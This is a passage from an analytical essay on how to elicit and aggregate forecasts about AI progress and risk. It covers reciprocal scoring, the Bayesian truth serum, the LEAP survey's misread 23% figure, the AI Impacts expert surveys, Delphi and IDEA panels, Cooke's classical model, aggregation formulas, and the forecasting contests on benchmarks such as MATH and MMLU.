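On the 50% figure, the main measure, the two paid groups performed almost identically (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. The standard errors were about 0.05 per group, so the true difference between their methods could still be 0.1, more than half of the improvement over the control group.

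The people paid for accuracy did slightly better on all five figures together (p = 0.03), but that measure is flawed. It adds up the squared distances between each figure and the outcome, so forecasters do best by giving the same number five times. The group paid for accuracy typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ranges on the other two, which may explain its advantage.

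The conditions also favoured reciprocal scoring. Participants read in their instructions that superforecasters were known to be very accurate and that accuracy was the best way to win. The superforecasters were competing on accuracy, so participants were trying to match people who had a direct incentive to get the answer right. When two teams forecast outcomes in 2050 and are rewarded only for agreeing with each other, neither has that incentive.

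The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19. They forecast the totals for 2020 and 2021, and then how the 2020 total would change if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. Nobody can observe what an unadopted policy would have done, so the researchers based prizes on how close forecasts were to the other team's median.

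The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both thought that combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000 in 2020 by their pooled estimate. Later research supported their view that banning large gatherings as well would add little. It gave less support to their view that the stay-at-home order was the best single policy, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

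Their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked, were much too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, with a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. These are only two outcomes from one pandemic, and other forecasts made at the time for 2020 were similar. Still, they show that skilled teams can agree and make the same large mistake.

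In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes departed from them, by about 15% on average. Some participants thought the other team was biased or lacked information they had.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring needs a group that forecasters trust to be accurate. Related methods try to get honest answers from people with no forecasting record. In the original form of peer prediction, the organiser uses one person's answer to calculate the probability of each answer another person might give, then pays the first person according to how well these probabilities predict the other's actual answer. Lying makes the prediction worse on average. However, the organiser must know everyone's initial beliefs and how their answers are related to calculate the probabilities.

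The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, scores answers without the organiser needing to know the outcome. Respondents give their own answer and estimate what percentage of the panel will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel say that AGI will exist by 2050, but the typical prediction was 25%. In Prelec's formula, "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though most of the panel chose "no". Respondents get a separate score for how well they predicted the percentages.

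Honest answers can still be wrong, but they earn a higher expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who believes "yes" therefore expects "yes" to be more common than other people predict. This assumes a large group whose members started from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Rival camps on AI may have started from different beliefs. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that a later version of the method works for small groups without shared starting beliefs.

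### When everyone shares the same error

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that forecasters may converge on a shared error. Karger and colleagues present a mathematical model in which forecasters do best by answering honestly, but it assumes that each person's research gives an estimate that is right on average, so that averaging many estimates gets close to the truth. If everyone's research is 15 years off in the same direction, the average will be too, and both teams will still get excellent reciprocal scores.

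Someone who notices the error has a reason to hide it. Suppose a forecaster believes that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 but is sure that the other team's median will be 2050. If they care only about the prize, they should say 2050. In the paper's model, a forecaster who cares equally about the prize and the truth would say 2042 or 2043.

The authors reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from each other, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of questions. But those questions mostly resolved within months, so the reply is much weaker for forecasts decades ahead. In a later report, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) concede that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They call intersubjective scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they reduce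 noise or bias, or help to predict events that can be observed.

The 2022 report proposes pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one, and checking both kinds of forecasts against early warning signs that resolve within a few years. It conjectures, without data, that reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly as the horizon lengthens, because quick feedback should make people more careful.

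The evidence is better for short horizons. Atanasov and Himmelstein analysed 515 forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, randomly splitting each person's questions in half. Closeness to the crowd's forecast on one half correlated at 0.60 with accuracy on the other, only somewhat below the 0.74 correlation between accuracy on the two halves. Agreement with the crowd can therefore identify skilled forecasters before any question resolves. But these questions typically lasted about three months, the crowd was fairly accurate, and nobody was paying forecasters to agree with it.

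For the same reason, a link between reciprocal scores and risk estimates would be hard to interpret. Suppose a tournament's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction is 2%. One participant believes 1%, another believes 20%, and each guesses a median halfway between their own estimate and the actual median. Their guesses will be 1.5% and 11%, so the less worried participant will get a far better reciprocal score. If many participants guessed this way, those with low risk estimates would tend to get better reciprocal scores even if the worried participants understood AI just as well. The correlation might instead mean that people who understand others' arguments become less worried, but the scores alone would not be enough to tell which explanation was right.

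### The 23% for rapid progress

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily people misread intersubjective questions. Members of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists then estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

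The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report and a forum post about it presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 30% chance of a world in which everyone on the panel picks "rapid" and a 70% chance of one in which nobody does. If they answer *x*, their expected squared error is

0.3(1 − *x*)² + 0.7*x*²

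which is lowest at *x* = 30%. Their expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − *x*) + 0.7*x*, or 0.3 + 0.4*x*, which is lowest at *x* = 0%. The same beliefs therefore lead to an answer of 30% under one scoring rule and 0% under the other.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (titotal, 2025), a post by a pseudonymous forum writer, reports that LEAP used squared error. Under that rule, a panelist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous should answer 30%. So should a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid.

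Yarrow Bouchard had raised the problem on the same forum in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), which compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all or nearly none of them will. Bouchard argues that someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 100%, and someone who sees a 49% chance should answer 0%. This is correct if answers are scored by absolute error but not if they are scored by squared error, so panelists needed to know the scoring rule and work out what it implied.

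Probably few did. titotal points out that the report mixed up three questions. Panelists had estimated a share of votes, but a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose a scenario, and the main text gave the probability of the scenario itself. David Mathers, a participating forecaster, admitted that he had misread the question as being about which scenario would get the most votes.

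The chance that progress is rapid can differ a lot from the chance that a panel will choose "rapid". In an example from titotal, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the total chance that it chooses "rapid" is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. The same arithmetic works for shares of votes, and in reverse. If the average expert expected "rapid" to get 90% of the votes if progress was rapid and 20% otherwise, an answer of 23% would imply that they gave rapid progress only a 4% chance. If they expected 90% and 10%, it would imply 16%.

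Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, arguing that a panel's verdict can stand in for an outcome that nobody can measure objectively. But he agreed that the report should have said "best matches". Ezra Karger, who helped develop reciprocal scoring, told titotal that the question also separated a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that panelist expected the group to think. The institute wanted a question it could score even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. Karger added that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support.

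Asking about votes is reasonable because the question has to be scoreable, but that doesn't justify reporting the answers as probabilities of progress. As titotal argues, a single number cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. The error affected one question out of 18, but that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and the institute had featured it when announcing the results. By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected both the report and the forum post to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

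The correction did not address a separate objection from Bouchard, who thought even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress and might have pushed people's answers upwards. Murphy replied that "slow" would still be the best match even if progress fell short of that scenario, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree this much about the present, they are unlikely to be unanimous in 2030, which makes it even harder to read their answers as probabilities.

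titotal suggests asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, the probability that each will get the most votes, and, for each scenario in turn, the share of the panel that would choose it if it came true. In titotal's view, the institute could score the second and third answers. It would still have no objective way to score the first, but that answer would show what panelists actually believe about AI progress.

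## Expert surveys and structured elicitation panels

The simplest way to collect forecasts from experts is to send them all the same questionnaire once. A survey can reach thousands of researchers, but respondents usually aren't scored on their accuracy and can't hear each other's reasons. They also have little incentive to spend more than a few minutes on a question about the 2040s.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the early polls on human-level AI in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom defined this as machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Later surveys used a much more demanding definition, so their dates aren't directly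 comparable.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The group invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

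| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Year when HLMI reaches a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed people it had invited by mistake. (For the 2022 survey, some publications give 2060 instead of 2059.)

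The 50% date moved 19 years closer in eight years, and most of that change came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT's release between those two surveys probably explains much of the change. But according to its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts also expanded its recruitment from two publication venues to six, so the two surveys had somewhat different kinds of respondents.

A separate 2019 survey makes the trend look less smooth. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers who had presented at two of the main machine-learning conferences. Together they gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, almost the same as in 2016. In another comparison with the 2016 survey, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected AI to reach many individual milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents did. Their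 forecasts for specific abilities seem to have been only loosely connected to their forecasts for human-level AI.

The year in the table can also differ from the typical respondent's 50% year. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, showing how their probability rises over time, then averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, 55% and 5% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so the method gives 2040, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably exist by then. A few firm sceptics can therefore make the date later. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the 2023 answers, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces his report and code that lets anyone try other methods on the same data.

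### How wording changes the answer

The largest known framing effect in these surveys comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. In the 2024 survey, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations.

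If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job made up of those tasks. Full automation of labour should therefore become possible no later than HLMI, but the survey puts it 56 years later. The forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which reproduces the group's summary, shows that different participants answered the two questions in 2023, so no individual has to be inconsistent to produce this result. But large groups drawn from the same pool of researchers shouldn't hold beliefs that differ by half a century, so the wording must account for most of the gap.

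AI Impacts asked when occupations would become automatable and told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the date for occupations is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Another possible explanation is that respondents had first considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. It is easier to agree that machines will do "every task" in the abstract than when thinking of a specific job, such as a surgeon's.

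The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, was harsher about the 2023 answers of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. He wondered whether respondents really expected the world to have AI that was better than people at everything and leave it unused for generations, and suspected that they hadn't thought very hard about it. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from over a century in 2022 to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but it's still larger than the total change in the HLMI date since 2016.

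AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, asking some people for the probability by fixed years and others for the year when fixed probabilities such as 10%, 50% and 90% would be reached. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way, but people give later dates when they start from fixed years. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. The published dates combine both forms. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 is smaller than this framing effect, but AI Impacts used nearly identical questions each time, so the trend is more trustworthy than any particular date.

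Answers about risk are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. Both results can be true, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance when prompted may still worry more about something else.

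The term "AGI" also makes surveys harder to compare. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups must overlap, so at least 18% of the respondents were forecasting a breakthrough within five years. The sample is small, and its definition of AGI is much less demanding than HLMI, so the survey isn't evidence that researchers have abandoned the 2042 date.

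### Who answers

Nine in ten of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey didn't respond. This matters only if their views differ from those of the researchers who did, which is hard to check. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups responded at similar rates, but such comparisons can use only what is known about everyone invited, which doesn't include their opinions about AI.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated how much this bias could distort the results. If researchers who worry about extinction are three times as likely to respond as those who don't, and 40% of respondents give extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance, the true share among everyone invited would be only about 20%. Under the same assumption, the 51% of respondents who gave at least 10% in the 2024 survey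 would shrink to 26%, still about a quarter of the field. A threefold difference probably overstates the bias.

Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts invites people. These researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased models, but they also have the commercial interests discussed earlier, so including more of them wouldn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

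### Checking the dated milestones

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but the surveys also include forecasts of narrower achievements, such as writing short, readable Python code for simple algorithms. The respondents' 50% date for this was around 2027 in the 2022 survey and around 2025 in the 2023 survey. Language models could arguably already do it by 2023 and could certainly do it by 2024, so the 2022 forecast was several years too late. The 2023 forecast is more worrying because the respondents gave a future date to something that had possibly already happened, which suggests that people who publish in AI may not have up-to-date knowledge of what the best systems can do.

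The 2023 respondents also gave AI at least a 50% chance of achieving several harder tasks by 2028. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists three examples: building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose), and writing a song that listeners can't distinguish from a new song by a popular musician. By October 2026, coding agents could build working web applications and fine-tune open models with little help, so on an ordinary reading AI has achieved the first two ahead of 2028. The song is harder to judge because the result depends on which listeners and musician are chosen and how many attempts the AI gets, and AI Impacts appointed nobody to decide.

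Early arrivals alone don't show that researchers are biased towards late dates. If a set of 50% dates is calibrated, AI should reach about half of the milestones before their dates and half after. Before 2028, though, only milestones that arrive early can show up as misses. A fair check has to wait until the dates have passed and include every milestone. The Python example is strong evidence that the forecast date was too late on one question. Together with the repeated shifts of the HLMI date to earlier years, it suggests a general tendency towards late dates, but we can't infer from this how many years to subtract from 2042.

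### Delphi

Unlike a one-off survey, a Delphi study has more than one anonymous round, and experts see each other's reasons between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate and easier for people to change their minds without embarrassment. The second round also reveals misunderstandings. If half the panel read "automate" as "could automate" and the other half as "will automate", their reasons will show it, and the organisers can fix the wording.

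The largest recent Delphi study on AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks, over the five years to 2030. For each risk, they assigned probabilities to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they adopt reasonable and cost-effective safeguards.

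The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe on current trajectories. With safeguards, only five stayed above 10%, although IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that all 24 stayed above 5%. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

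The researchers warn against combining the 18 probabilities into an overall risk, according to the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The categories overlap, since an AI-enabled cyberattack might count as a weapon, a dangerous capability and a result of competition between companies. If each probability were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event.

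The definition of catastrophe also covers events as different as more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina alone caused losses that large in 2005. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study, says people would consider risks of this size intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. His comparison would be more convincing if the panel had given separate probabilities for deaths and for financial losses.

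The experts did not reach a consensus on priorities after three rounds. When they named their top three concerns, 26.8% of the panel chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk. A Delphi study that reports only its final averages would hide this disagreement.

Agreement in a Delphi study can also be misleading. Suppose an expert starts at 2%, sees that the panel's median is 12%, and moves to 8%. Perhaps the panel's reasons were good, or perhaps the expert just didn't want to be an outlier. If dissenters are more likely to drop out between rounds, the answers will converge even if nobody has learned anything. The panel here consisted of AI risk specialists, most of whom were probably worried about AI before they chose that career, and adding more rounds would not correct for this.

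### The IDEA protocol

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, which adds open discussion to the Delphi method. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

Suppose ten experts are forecasting the best score on a new benchmark a year from now. They first investigate the question alone, and each privately gives, in order, the lowest plausible score, the highest plausible score, a best guess, and their confidence that the result will fall within the range. People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it and give ranges that are too narrow, so the protocol has them consider both extremes first.

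The experts then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator. The facilitator looks for different readings of the question and asks for evidence that might explain the highest and lowest answers, without aiming for agreement. An expert may know, for instance, that the developer is about to replace the hardest problems. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

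Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the organisers have to convert their ranges to a common level, such as 80%. If an expert's best guess is 40 points, with a 60% chance that the score will be between 30 and 55, the usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower end becomes 40 − 10 × 80/60 = 26.7 and the upper end becomes 40 + 15 × 80/60 = 60. This approximation works poorly near the limits of a scale. On a 100-point scale, widening the range around a best guess of 90 can easily push the upper end past 100.

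IDEA gives experts a better chance to test each other's arguments than Delphi does, but it is less anonymous, because people can usually guess who defended which number once they start talking. A private second estimate helps, since nobody has to concede in front of the group. The protocol is also limited to small groups, so it is unsuitable for 272 people, let alone 2,000.

### Cooke's classical model

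Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert equal weight. In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke began developing an alternative, the classical model, which weights experts by their performance. Risk analysts have used it in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, where people must make decisions before a long forecasting record is available.

In one sitting, the experts answer target questions, whose answers the organisers want to learn, and seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know but the experts don't. For every question, each expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates. Over many seed questions, 5% of the answers should fall below a calibrated expert's lowest estimate, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest estimate.

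Suppose there are 20 seed questions, so the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. A cautious expert gets 2, 8, 8 and 2, while an overconfident one gets 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If *s* is the observed share in each interval and *p* the expected share, the organisers calculate

2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

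and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The cautious expert's total is 1.8, which gives a calibration score of 0.62. The overconfident expert's total is 20.4, for a score of 0.00014.

Scoring calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so they also get an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. If answers can lie between 0 and 100, the overconfident expert gets an information score of 1.15 for typically naming 40, 50 and 60, and the cautious expert gets 0.04 for naming 10, 50 and 90. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores. The cautious expert still gets about 140 times as much weight as the overconfident one, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight, and the organisers choose the minimum that gives the combined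 forecast the best score on the seed questions.

With so few seed questions, the weights depend heavily on luck. If two more of the 20 answers had fallen outside the cautious expert's ranges, one on each side, the expert's calibration score would have dropped from 0.62 to 0.10. Someone whose ranges miss the answer 20% of the time could easily get either result. Judging the combined forecast on the same seed questions that determined the weights also makes it look better than it is. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the questions and score the combined forecast on the rest.

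The model is most useful when the seed questions resemble the target questions. Organisers could seed a forecast of next year's benchmark scores with recent results that the experts haven't yet seen, though they would have to stop the experts from looking up the answers. They have no comparable questions with known answers for a forecast of the year in which machines will do every task. An expert's ranges for last month's scores might show whether the expert is generally overconfident, but not how well they can forecast 2042.

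### Combining probabilities

Every panel has to combine many answers into one forecast, and the choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of experts. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers' mean estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power was 18.3%, but the median was 10%. Both figures are correct, so journalists can report whichever suits their story.

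Suppose four experts give an event probabilities of 1%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 0.667. The geometric mean of these odds is the fourth root of their product, 0.079, which corresponds to a probability of 7.3%. Extremizing pushes an aggregate further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds become 0.022, a probability of 2.2%.

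| Method | Aggregate forecast |
|---|---|
| Mean | 14% |
| Median | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with exponent 1.5 | 2.2% |

The highest result is more than six times the lowest. If a regulator had to act on any risk above 10%, whether it acted would depend on the choice of formula. The Delphi finding that 18 of 24 risks exceed 10% also depends on that choice.

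The mean is the right choice if one of the experts has the correct probability and we have no idea which. Each then has a one in four chance of being right, and the total probability is the average of the four. This fits disagreements between rival theories. If the expert at 40% believes that present methods are enough for human-level AI and the others believe they aren't, a compromise of 7.3% gives too little weight to a theory that nobody has refuted. However, one expert can have a large influence on the mean. If the expert at 40% had said 90%, the mean would have been 26.5%.

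The median wouldn't have moved. The median therefore suits large, unpaid surveys, where some people misread the question or type an extra zero. But it would also stay the same if an expert moved from 40% to 90% for an excellent reason.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the experts have seen much the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength by a random amount. It also gives consistent results if all four experts learn something that triples the odds of the event, because the odds can be tripled before or after the forecasts are combined without changing the answer. With the ordinary mean, tripling them before gives 27% and tripling them after gives 33%. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the expert at 1% had said 0.01%, the geometric mean would have fallen from 7.3% to 2.4%, and an answer of 0% would have made it zero. The ordinary mean would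 have barely changed in either case.

Extremizing is justified if the experts have different evidence. Each expert stays fairly close to their starting probability because they have seen only some of the evidence, and someone who had seen all of it would move further. If all four had started at 50% and had completely independent evidence, the correct exponent would be 4, and the aggregate would be about 0.004%. An exponent of 1.5 assumes that most of the evidence is shared.

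The usual formula also assumes that everyone started at 50%, which is seldom reasonable for a rare event. If the experts had started from a base rate of 10%, their evidence would have lowered their estimates only slightly on average, and extremizing relative to that base rate gives 6.3%. If they had started from 5%, their evidence would have raised their estimates, and the same exponent gives 8.9%. So extremizing can raise or lower the aggregate depending on the experts' starting point, which organisers rarely ask about.

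Forecasters on geopolitical questions often had separate information, and extremizing improved their aggregates. AI experts mostly read the same papers and see the same benchmark results, but disagree about what these mean. For most AI questions, this favours the ordinary mean or the geometric mean without extremizing. Employees of AI companies may be an exception because they know about unreleased models. The next section covers forecasting tournaments, which provide some measurements of how much aggregation helps on AI questions.

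### From capabilities to consequences

In some elicitation studies, forecasters assume certain AI capabilities and estimate what would follow from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI could dramatically speed up its own development. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18%, apparently among the superforecasters, in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

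This last figure, a conditional forecast, is more informative than the other two. If AI systems begin to outperform people on month-long projects, the superforecasters would move most of the way to the specialists' current view. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will reach that milestone, which people can check much sooner than they can measure six years of progress. Even then, the superforecasters would consider a dramatic acceleration unlikely. They seem to expect other bottlenecks, such as the time needed to find out whether a new algorithm improves a model.

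A policymaker can't tell from a benchmark score how much damage to expect, so SaferAI, a French non-profit, tested whether experts could estimate this in a structured way. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues describe a pilot study in which experts used information about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. The researchers considered the method promising but in need of improvement.

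A larger SaferAI study from the same year, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, contains nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Some estimates came from a Delphi study with human experts and others from language models simulating experts, both based on scores on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks.

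Suppose, for example, that 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If experts think that an AI model with a certain Cybench score would let each group make 15 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, the expected damage rises to $22.5 million. Experts may find it easier to estimate these inputs than to estimate the total directly, and anyone who disagrees with the result can see which number to dispute.

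Errors in the four estimates also multiply. If each could be wrong by a factor of two, the total will typically be wrong by a factor of about four if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 if they all lean the same way. The SaferAI researchers represent uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of possible values for each estimate and calculates the damage for each combination. The resulting range is only as reliable as the assumptions about how the errors are related. Those assumptions are harder to judge with the simulated experts, because answers from the same language model are likely to share its mistakes, and a hundred of them may contain little more information than one.

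## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks

Most of the forecasts in the previous section are about events still years away. Two contests from 2021 and 2022 included questions about benchmark scores only a few years ahead, and enough of those questions have resolved to show how accurate the forecasters were.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH benchmark, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, MMLU, a video-recognition test, and a test of how well models classify images altered to fool them.

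| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, and the other two scores were inside them. On four independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more such intervals only about 5% of the time. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters didn't expect it to reach 52% until 2025. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt told a workshop that progress on MATH had been much faster than they predicted.

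The size of the error for 2022 depended on a single day. Google published the result for its Minerva model on 30 June, the day the question closed, raising the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasts for later years are harder to excuse, because Minerva achieved in 2022 roughly the score that forecasters expected in 2025.

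The Hypermind forecasters had little reason to work hard, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that without this limit his 90% interval might have included the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Its forecasters had no limit on their distribution and gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

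Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had been surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. But he had no recorded forecasts from researchers, only impressions from conversations.

### Researchers and superforecasters in the second round

In July 2022, after Minerva's results were published, Steinhardt forecast the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The actual scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The Metaculus crowd had expected slightly faster progress, and he judged its forecasts slightly better than his own.

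Hypermind's forecasters did worst. The MATH score was within their range, but the MMLU score was far above it, for the second year running. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had estimated that combining the advantages of two existing models would give 74.2%. One forecaster had known GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and declined to answer for that reason. Forecasts like this may miss such information because the people who have it have promised not to share it.

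Steinhardt also compared AI experts with superforecasters, using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants had forecast scores for 2024, not 2023, so he measured their forecasts against what Metaculus expected for 2024 a year later. A result should exceed a calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave the 2024 results these chances of exceeding each group's 95th percentile:

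| Group | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

Both groups were overconfident by this measure, and the superforecasters were more so. In their first forecasts, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Many had not noticed that Minerva had just reached 50%. The experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva in time.

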